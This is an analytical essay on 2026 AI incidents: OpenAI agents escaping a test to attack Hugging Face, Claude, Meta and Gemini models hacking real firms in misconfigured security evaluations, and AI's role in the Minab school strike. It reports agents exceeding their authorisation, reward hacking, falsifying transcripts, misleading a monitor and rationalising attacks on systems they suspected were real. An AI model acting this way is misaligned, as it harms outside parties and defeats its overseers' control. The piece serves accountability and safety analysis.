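In August, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein, who writes about how complex systems fail, drew a lesson from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). He treats an AI agent that runs other software as a control system, like an autopilot. Under Ashby's law, the more situations a controller must handle, the more complex it has to be. A capable agent is therefore hard to predict, and surprising behaviour by complex controllers has contributed to some of the worst accidents, such as those of the Boeing 737 MAX.

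People can usually predict what their colleagues will do. A colleague who used unknown software flaws to get around the company's security just to finish a piece of work would seem unreasonable. Hochstein expects agents to become harder to predict in this way as they become more capable. He does not divide the blame between OpenAI and its models. Accident researchers in the same tradition, such as Erik Hollnagel, tend to explain a disaster as a combination of several everyday weaknesses, each of which might have been harmless alone.

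The Hugging Face incident fits that description well. Removing the unsolvable tasks, the shared package store, the persistent model or the decision to continue in June would have prevented the attack or made it very different. In its technical report, OpenAI similarly blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

But its list of those events includes only impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. It doesn't include any decisions by staff. The combination was also not unexpected by July, because it had occurred in May and one of OpenAI's teams had seen some of it.

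The opposite danger is concluding only that an incident had many causes. Nearly every accident does, as in the payment case at the start, so that conclusion does not help a company decide what to repair first or a court decide who should pay. METR has called for independent "root cause" investigations of agents' misbehaviour. Many accident researchers dislike the term "root cause", but the questions METR wants answered, as The Decoder reports them, include which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active, and an inquiry that answered them would find more than one cause.

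### Is safety a property of the model?

Nguyen and colleagues reject the idea of "AI safety as a model property". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had criticized the same idea in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. Mihir Kshirsagar, one of Nguyen's co-authors, commented on a draft of that piece.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a harmful web page. The email itself may be ordinary. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't show to the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore also have to refuse to write legitimate ones, including honest advertising. Whether an output is safe depends on facts that the model does not have, so it makes little sense to ask if a model is safe without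 saying where and how someone will use it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

They also suggest that people like to believe safety is a property of the model because companies could then certify a model before release and would be liable only when its guarantees failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about people misusing models, and they thought its argument applied "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. They also said that aligning models was still useful. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help anyone decide where a given measure belongs.

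The original argument is weakest for accidents that involve reward hacking, and the Hugging Face incident was one. The phishing example works because the model lacks the relevant facts, but many of OpenAI's agents had them. They wrote that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task and went ahead anyway. Ignorance therefore does not explain their behaviour, though a scanner may still be the best defence against such agents.

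A table with invented numbers shows how the evidence from training is relevant to the question. Suppose engineers run two models 10,000 times each in two scaffolds and count the runs in which an agent attacks an outside system.

| | Test scaffold | Production scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 | 10 |
| Model B | 100 | 1 |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can't say how dangerous model A is without specifying its scaffold, since the answer changes a hundredfold from one scaffold to another. But the danger of the test scaffold also changes tenfold depending on the model, so safety in this example depends on the combination of model and scaffold.

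The hundredfold drop with the production scaffold shows the effect of changing the scaffold. OpenAI's training records come closer to showing the effect of changing the model, because they follow one model as its weights change. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing rose during training, which suggests that safety depends partly on the model. Growing ability or a changed mix of tasks may explain part of this, but the rise is still hard to reconcile with the claim by Nguyen and colleagues that the outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". People chose the rewards but not what the model learned from them, and an investigator needs to know both.

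### What the ignored alerts do to the warning

Some facts also count against Cotra's reading. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the breach, and in June they let the run continue although they had traced the activity to its source. The July attack is therefore poor evidence that people cannot detect or stop such agents, because staff had detected them and did not try to stop them.

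Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. This is true if control means the ability to shut them down. OpenAI was able to end the runs when it decided to in July, and nothing in the published record suggests that the agents resisted. The claim does not hold for confinement, because OpenAI failed to contain the agents while they worked in May and again in July, after a repair. Both sides can therefore be right about July when one says that the agents were controllable and the other that security did not contain them.

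The claim that future agents will be harder to shut down is a forecast. The July evidence supports part of it, since the agents had begun to falsify their own transcripts, though only in small tests. The ignored alerts support another part, though people who blame management may not welcome that reading. If staff at a leading company can identify a group of agents breaking the rules and let them continue, agents trying to hide their activity would not need to hide it very well.

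Nguyen and colleagues also mention at least a dozen other security incidents involving OpenAI that became known later. These might be the result of bad management, something in OpenAI's models, or both. Only a comparison with companies that run similar tests more carefully would show which.

### Facts and responsibility

Much of the dispute would continue even if everybody agreed on the facts. The factual questions are these.

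| Question | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Did anybody tell the agents to attack Hugging Face? | No, and neither side disputes this |
| Did the agents only do what the task asked? | No; it limited them to one intended vulnerability |
| Would ending the run in June have prevented the attack? | Yes, if the tests had stayed off until staff understood the agents' behaviour |
| Did training make the behaviour more likely? | Probably, though no experiment has confirmed it |
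| Would the production scaffold have prevented the attack? | Perhaps; nobody has published a test with a large group of agents |
| Will abler models get out of better sandboxes? | Unknown |

Several people got the point in the second row wrong in July. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (Mogull, 2026) makes the same point in its title. Neither Woodward nor Mogull had seen the August reports, which describe the limit in that row.

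Logs can't show how careful a company should be when it tests a dangerous model, or whether it should have run the test at all. Facts still bear on these questions of responsibility, above all on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. On this point, people who see the incident as a warning about AI have, perhaps unintentionally, helped those who blame management. Safety researchers had predicted for years that an agent might break out of a test and attack someone, and a company that knew of those predictions has less excuse for being surprised. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face, when it first announced the intrusion, said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting.

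Not For Private Gain (2026), which assesses whether OpenAI has kept to its restructuring agreements, lists the decisions employees made: how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do when they found that models were coordinating, and how soon to resume. It holds that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI must answer for those decisions, however strange the models' behaviour was.

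A reader can accept most of both accounts. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued in July that AI companies are responsible for what their models do and that they do not fully control those models. Similarly, someone who keeps a tiger does not fully control it, but the law has never treated the tiger's independence as a defence.

### "Escape", "rogue" and the headlines

Much of the argument was about words. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, a column for Fortune, objected to saying that AI models "escape", as if they were prisoners, or "hallucinate", when other software would be said to malfunction. He argued that this language helps the companies, because the public thinks less about the people who built the agents when it thinks of the agents as autonomous. He quoted Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, on "accountability laundering", in which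 designers, deployers and customers each blame somebody else.

The column also shows how the correction can go too far. Ahmed quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that some Anthropic agents had done exactly what people told them to do. A few paragraphs later, Ahmed cites the UK's AI Security Institute as reporting that such agents had, "without specific prompting", created fake identities to push malicious code.

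The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went furthest in the other direction, in a widely read essay that described the message boards as a series of civilisations, compared two agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and called the end of an agent's run a "death". Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected that this distracts from the failures of people at OpenAI. Patel replied that nobody can make sense of such behaviour without words like "intention" and "motivation" (Gizmodo, *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*). Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that treating agents as human-like is useful because it better predicts what they will do.

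Goedecke's test is a good one, and it supports some of Patel's words more than others. If "the agents were trying to find out how the grader worked", we would expect them to go on after they had the flag, and they did. Calling the end of a run a death doesn't help us predict anything further. Such language is also difficult to avoid altogether. Olson's own column begins with agents that "deceived their human overseers", although the deception METR documented was aimed mainly at an automated grader.

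Whether the agent went "rogue" is harder to judge because people mean different things by the word. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the term fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. Woodward, who denied that the agent had gone rogue, apparently had rebellion in mind, so the two men disagree mainly about what the word means.

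Ten headlines from 21 July to 18 September give a rough idea of how the press divided the roles. OpenAI is the grammatical subject of five. In three of these it is talking about its models:

- Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)
- The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026)
- NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, above nearly the same text

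Forlini writes in a fourth that OpenAI and outside firms "publish reports". Only the fifth, from Axios on 26 August, gives the company a part in the events before the breach, with the words "saw warning signs".

Two of the five headlines have AI as their subject: ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, which continues with how OpenAI's models "breached" Hugging Face, and The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. The subject of the other three is a hack in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), discoveries in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and a report in Bolt's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026).

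These ten are not a random sample, and four come from one outlet, so they can't show what the press as a whole did. They do show that counting grammatical subjects is not enough. In coverage of the PocketOS incident, the agent was usually the subject and did the deleting. Here the company is the subject more often than the AI, but mostly because it is explaining or publishing something. "Rogue" appears in four of the ten, including one that Fortune ran less than three weeks after Ahmed complained about the word.

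### Does "misaligned" excuse the developer?

OpenAI's own reports rely more on "misaligned" than on "rogue". Nguyen and colleagues treat the two words as equally helpful to the company, but a misaligned model is one that pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer or operator did not intend. By calling the model misaligned, OpenAI denies that it wanted the attack, which hardly anyone had alleged, but admits a defect in a model it trained. The word therefore does not clear the company of carelessness.

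OpenAI says reward hacking was a primary driver of the incident, cites its own work on the problem from a decade ago, and admits that it had rewarded some of the behaviour during training. A critic could rely almost entirely on these passages to argue that the company knew of the danger and made it worse.

Calling a model misaligned can excuse an operator that bought the model from another company. If Crane had called Claude misaligned after losing his database, he would have moved blame from PocketOS to Anthropic. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both developer and operator, so the term only moves blame within the company, from the people who ran the test to the people who trained the model.

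Nguyen and colleagues are more convincing about how the word affects what an investigator looks into. The evidence about a model's training belongs to the company, takes experts to interpret, and may never yield a clear answer. The decision of 27 June is much easier to investigate, because a few people advised letting the run continue and an investigator can ask them why.

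## Misconfigured security tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown flaws to get out of their test environment, but several of Anthropic's models reached the internet because somebody had left their tests connected to it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own security test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Staff found a fourth in August. A search of about 481 million further transcripts found nothing else as serious.

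All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to measure how well their models can hack. As in ExploitGym, the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a flag, but these tests set the task in a story about a fictional company. Anthropic's prompts told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but none of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

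| Model | What was wrong with the test | Signs that the systems were real | How the model treated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Open internet access; the command for giving up did not work | Machines with no clear link to the exercise, one holding a person's private data | Called them part of the exercise, with a few brief doubts |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Open internet access; the fictional company shared its name with a real website | A live site with 433 users | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
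| Claude Mythos 5 | Login details inside the test opened a route to the internet | Genuine security certificates, protection against bots, demands for an email address | Explained them as features of an elaborate simulation |
| Internal research model | The target machines had internet access; the main one shut down after 24 hours | Genuine certificates, later a real company's name | Ran checks and decided the internet was a replica; stopped on recognising the company |

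Opus 4.7 downloaded user records and deleted an account. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 each got into systems belonging to an unrelated party.

### Anthropic revises its verdict

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. By late August, TechSpot reported, the company was describing a "failure of operational security" and models that were not "perfectly aligned".

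On 9 September Anthropic went further in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, or reading the evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, or a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could hurt somebody. Anthropic still named the configuration error as the proximate cause and said that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated test. But it added that a model should behave well when other protections fail, and these models had not.

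The July conclusion relied heavily on the models' reasoning traces. Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, and the investigators took this to be what it believed. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. The reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions with access to the reasoning and about 50 per cent without it.

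### Would a careful agent have stopped?

Anthropic doesn't put it this way, but its second verdict implies that a model should be judged by whether a careful agent with the same information would have stopped. Courts judge negligence in a similar way, by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Limiting the agent to the same information rules out hindsight, so what counts against a model is that it had grounds to suspect the systems were real, not that they turned out to be. A careful agent also doesn't need to be certain before it stops, since it can check or leave the system alone.

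Opus 4.7 fails this test most clearly, because it knew the company was real. It did not have permission, but when Anthropic's engineers interrupted copies of the transcript with questions, it said in 75 per cent of its answers that it was authorised. When they asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The engineers also replayed the moment when it found the site. It accessed the site in about 69 per cent of replays. When they added a banner forbidding access, that fell to 23 per cent, and it mostly just read pages. Unprompted, the model raised the question of authorisation in 1.5 per cent of replays.

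Before publishing the package, Mythos 5 wrote that doing so on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It never tested this systematically, although it took more than 1,300 further actions before the package went online. When engineers interrupted a copy of the transcript early on, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. They asked why it was proceeding, and it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent. Even a 5 per cent chance should have stopped it, because on average one in twenty agents accepting that risk would be attacking strangers for a test score.

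Anthropic's engineers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly said so of only 1 per cent. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the engineers asked the copies directly and showed them each result without the preceding context, so presumably nobody had told them that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may reflect the original model's reasonable trust in its prompt.

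A better comparison gives other models the whole transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to the plan. Mythos 5 declined to take the next step in about 23 per cent of these replays. All eight of the other Claude models declined more often, two of them every time. This shows that the weights mattered, but the test covers only a single step, and a model may abandon another model's plan more readily than its own. Nobody has published this kind of test for Grok.

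The research model is a closer case. Like a careful agent, it spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, but it reached the wrong answer, as it did in 75 per cent of replays. It then attacked machines that it took to be other contestants' targets, which a careful contestant would have hesitated to do even in a simulation. It stopped when it finally recognised a real company, and Anthropic cited this in July as a hopeful sign. Replays from that point weaken that evidence, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of them.

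The research model and the early Opus 4.6 might both have stopped much sooner if they'd had a working way to give up. When engineers rewrote the research model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's own harness prevented it. Opus 4.6 could still have left other people's machines alone, but Anthropic considers its case the least worrying of the four, which seems fair.

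### The objection that the model believed its instructions

It is hard to fault the model for relying on Anthropic's false prompt when it couldn't check with a colleague. Test designers often add realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that the target is real, and the model had been ordered to attack something. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar draws the same lesson he drew from the Hugging Face break-in, which he had called more a containment story than an attacker story. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports the view that neither company's hacks would have happened without prompting.

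Training makes the objection stronger, because many of Claude's training tasks take place on mock websites, where it is correct to conclude "this isn't real." A model that has been right about this thousands of times will tend to conclude the same when it is unsure. A model that readily disbelieved its operator would also cause problems.

The false prompt excuses the models' first assumption that everything was simulated, but it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which carried on after it had stopped believing this. The belief excuses Mythos 5 only if its conduct depended on it. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run with stronger signs that the target was real, added just before the model committed to publishing. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before.

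A more explicit correction did work. When the output included a statement that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated registry instead. This partly supports the objection, because one accurate sentence about the host would probably have prevented the worst incident, and the operator had told the model the opposite.

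Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a separate test where it had not been misled about its internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access, and it still took a series of unauthorised actions.

In July, Anthropic thought that telling the models which systems were off limits would have helped, but its later experiments suggest that such a rule can quickly become less effective. A reminder to attack only the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns came in between. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start might have had little effect by the end.

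Faults in the model's conduct also trace back to the people who trained it. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these impossible tasks showed less biased reasoning.

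Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack to see which models would carry it out. None of its released models did, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that engineers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs. OpenAI has not reported an experiment of this kind. The result supports OpenAI's suspicion about its own training, though it comes from a different company's model and a much easier attack.

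### Meta and Google

In early August Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had gained access to three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the fictional target again had a real company's name, and that Irregular attributed the incident to the same security issues as the other developers' cases. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found publicly available in the others. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined the companies were real, that it did no damage,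 and that its behaviour was not misalignment.

Anthropic and Google reached opposite verdicts on similar tests. Gemini's conduct may have been better, since Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company. But Gemini stopped only after it had gained access. A careful agent might have stopped earlier, depending on what it could see at the time, which Google's reported statement doesn't describe. Anthropic also had a model that stopped by itself, and replays showed that this was probably luck.

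Press accounts of the Meta incident give much the same facts in different orders. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, for CNN, opens by adding Meta to the companies "with AI agents going rogue", mentions an inadvertent error in the second paragraph, and gives Irregular's misconfiguration in the third. CTV News put the testing partner's error in its first sentence. An Associated Press story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) first reports that the model reached the internet "on its own", then two paragraphs later quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration let it. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, refers to "a misconfigured AI model", which moves the fault from the test environment to the model.

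Coverage of Google varied just as much. CNA's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), whose headline The Indian Express also used, describes Google's AI as acting "autonomously" in its first sentence and mentions Irregular's test in the second. The text directly below the headline of Geller's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (2026) blames defects in the testing environment. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) says under its headline that "the details point to human error on this one."

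"Broke out" is accurate for OpenAI's agents but misdescribes a test with open internet access. Fortune still used the phrase in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), although Anthropic had said that Claude used an open path and made no deliberate attempt to escape. The headline would lead readers to want stronger containment, when the first repair was to check whether internet access was blocked.

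### When a party investigates itself

Irregular published its own postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. The postmortem blames "human oversight", meaning a slip, for the fictional company's name, and says that internet access was available unintentionally. It adds that the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any model, because most leading models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. This argument is about ability and doesn't address whether the models should have tried. Irregular has little reason to press that question, because its customers are the developers of those models.

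The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Surrey professor Alan Woodward as saying, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." He pointed out that Irregular gives three reasons for the name clash: its staff made a mistake, the real domain was little known, and new domains can appear after a test is built. Irregular's plan to recheck names continuously would directly address only the third. The UK institute, by contrast, had named the models in its own incidents, said how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and promised an independent review.

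Anthropic was the developer, operator and investigator. It could replay its models from any step, examine their internal activity and train new versions for comparison, which gave it evidence that no outsider could have produced. It could also choose the questions and the examples. Its September conclusion is more believable because it went against the company's interests and reversed a more favorable one from July. But the same investigators had reached the July conclusion, and an outsider would have had no easy way to correct it.

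Anthropic has criticized itself less over the configuration. In July it described a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but a month later it wrote of "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment", which leaves out its own part. Yet a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on how to run these tests, which typically have internet access. If that is right, the connection may have been normal for Irregular, and Anthropic was at least partly at fault for telling its models that there was none. The messages between the two companies would help settle this, but neither has published them with its account.

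Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic's staff discovered the fourth incident before the investigation began, while gathering transcripts for METR. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers could now use the company's internal systems much as its employees do, and that this raised questions about their independence. At OpenAI, by comparison, the outside researchers had depended on transcripts that the company supplied.

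## The Minab school strike: targeting software, old intelligence and human decisions

A missile strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The US military was using AI to help select targets, and people began blaming AI for the strike within days. Most of what has since come out about the causes comes from anonymous officials. No outsider has records comparable to what OpenAI's agents wrote while they worked, which METR's researchers could read.

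### What is established

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian officials have said at least 175. The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building had once been part of that base. Satellite images that The New York Times (2026) examined show that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. They also show three public entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

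The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door that day, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US was responsible for the strike and that it was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The US government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in the summer he told reporters "I don't think it was us", as Iron Mountain Daily News (2026) reported. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation.

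Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the US had intentionally targeted the school building and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. Officers can aim at a building on purpose without knowing that it is a school, so the finding doesn't establish that they knew. In the passages of the UN report that have appeared in the press, the mission describes the US as reckless because it knew there was a substantial risk of hitting something civilian and went ahead. A person briefed on an early American assessment told CBS News that it found the US had probably hit the school in error because of old intelligence. Both accounts could be true, and both suggest looking for the cause in the target file rather than the missile. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have done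 more to make its legal case convincing.

### From an old record to a missile

The targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. Anthropic's Claude reportedly runs inside it, so Maven is a scaffold for Claude, though it also does a lot that doesn't involve Claude. The US military was the operator, and the intelligence databases were part of the infrastructure.

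The fullest account of the Pentagon's review is a Bloomberg investigation of 18 September, whose sources were officials involved in the review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the investigation.

| Link in the chain | What officials or reporters describe | Public evidence tying it to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence record | It still labelled the school building as military | The strongest of any link; accounts from March to September agree |
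| Target list | Officers took coordinates from the old record without rechecking it | Considerable, but from anonymous sources |
| Maven | It recommended the site for the first day | Officials blame people's reliance on it; nobody has reported a malfunction |
| Claude | It summarises documents and helps identify points of interest | None for this target |
| Human approval | Reviewers let the target through | Officials describe missing checks, but not who approved the strike or what they saw |
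| Missile | Tomahawks hit the building | None |

The first link failed in at least two ways. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed Central Command, the headquarters running the war, a target code that marked the school as a military building. When such data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had. It later emerged that one analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the remarks never reached the people who planned the strike.

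The target list gave the military another chance to catch the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that staff choose in advance and military lawyers examine. If anyone had identified a school there, the compound would have come off the list. But the list was long, and according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, staff had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. In July, three sources told CNN about repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Senior officers ignored those warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

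Maven then received the site along with other candidates and recommended it for the opening day, which was unsurprising because the site's record described a Revolutionary Guard facility. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike, and could have asked for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone did. The military had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of these teams looked at the Minab site before the launch.

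There is much less evidence about Claude. The New York Times wrote in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to point out places of interest to intelligence officers. The Decoder wrote that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Other accounts give about the same number for Maven as a whole. Attributing the figure to Claude may lead readers to think it chose the school, which no published evidence supports.

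Logs could settle whether Claude contributed to the error. It may not have processed the file at all. If it received a document that mentioned the school and left the school out of its summary, it made an error that mattered. But if its input never included the analyst's remarks or the school's website, even a perfect summary would have described a naval base.

### How the blame moved

Some people suspected early on that AI had played a part in the strike. Reporters were already writing about Claude because the Pentagon had just fallen out publicly with Anthropic over the model's military uses. AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* relays a 6 March article suggesting that an AI program had flagged the school from archived intelligence. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported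 that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Central Command had already declined to comment on AI's role.

By then, accounts of the cause were changing. The New York Times reported on 11 March that investigators had considered AI and other data software as possible causes, but that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. A week later, Albergotti wrote that the speculation about AI was wrong and that the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photos were to blame. The Guardian's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* also argued that the attention to Claude was misplaced, because the targeting system was Maven.

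In June The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision. If the developer's chief executive cannot say what the model did, a lack of public evidence against Claude does not clear it. Only the operator is likely to have the logs.

Bloomberg's September investigation again named software as a factor, but in a different role. Its sources listed bad intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on Palantir's Maven software. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who knew the company's contracts also said the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

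Other writers soon simplified the finding. Torpey's headline described over-reliance on AI as "contributing" to the strike. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, attributed a failure by the software's users to the software itself, although his first paragraph lists old intelligence and a "gutted" civilian-protection office. A French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, describes Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike in its title but as one of three contributing factors in its summary. Truthdig's opinion piece *Release the Minab Report* presented a different model, Grok, as the suspect.

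The Pentagon could end some of this guesswork by releasing its report. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

### Over-reliance without a malfunction

Over-reliance on AI is a different cause from model error, in which a model gives a wrong answer to the question it received. People over-rely on software when they trust it to do a job it isn't doing, which can happen even if every part of it works as designed. According to Bloomberg's sources, some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why.

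If that is right, Maven's mere presence may have made the checking worse. Officers with a paper file know that nobody has checked it since its date, but if they believe the program has compared all the sources, they may skip a check that it never made. A more accurate targeting model would not fix this and might make it worse, because people would trust it more.

Speed matters too, because staff who prepare more targets come across more outdated records, even if the quality of the data stays the same. Suppose one record in 200 describes a building that has since changed its use. Staff who prepare 50 targets a day will come across such a record about once every four days. If software lets them prepare 1,000 a day, they will come across five a day. These numbers are invented, but US forces did hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less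 time for confirmation.

Palantir denies that it had a duty to find bad intelligence, but that is a claim about responsibility and doesn't settle whether a warning from Maven would have prevented the strike. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This shows that such checks can be built, but not that they would have flagged the school. It is also unclear who should have asked for them. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

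Albergotti went further and argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can process more images and public information than people can. That depends on what information the AI is given. A system that searched the web for the address might well have found the school, but one that read only the old record would have passed the target on, as Maven did.

### The moral crumple zone and its reverse

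The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how, when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation that automation had given them little practice in. Ryan, Porter and colleagues make a similar point with their "liability sink".

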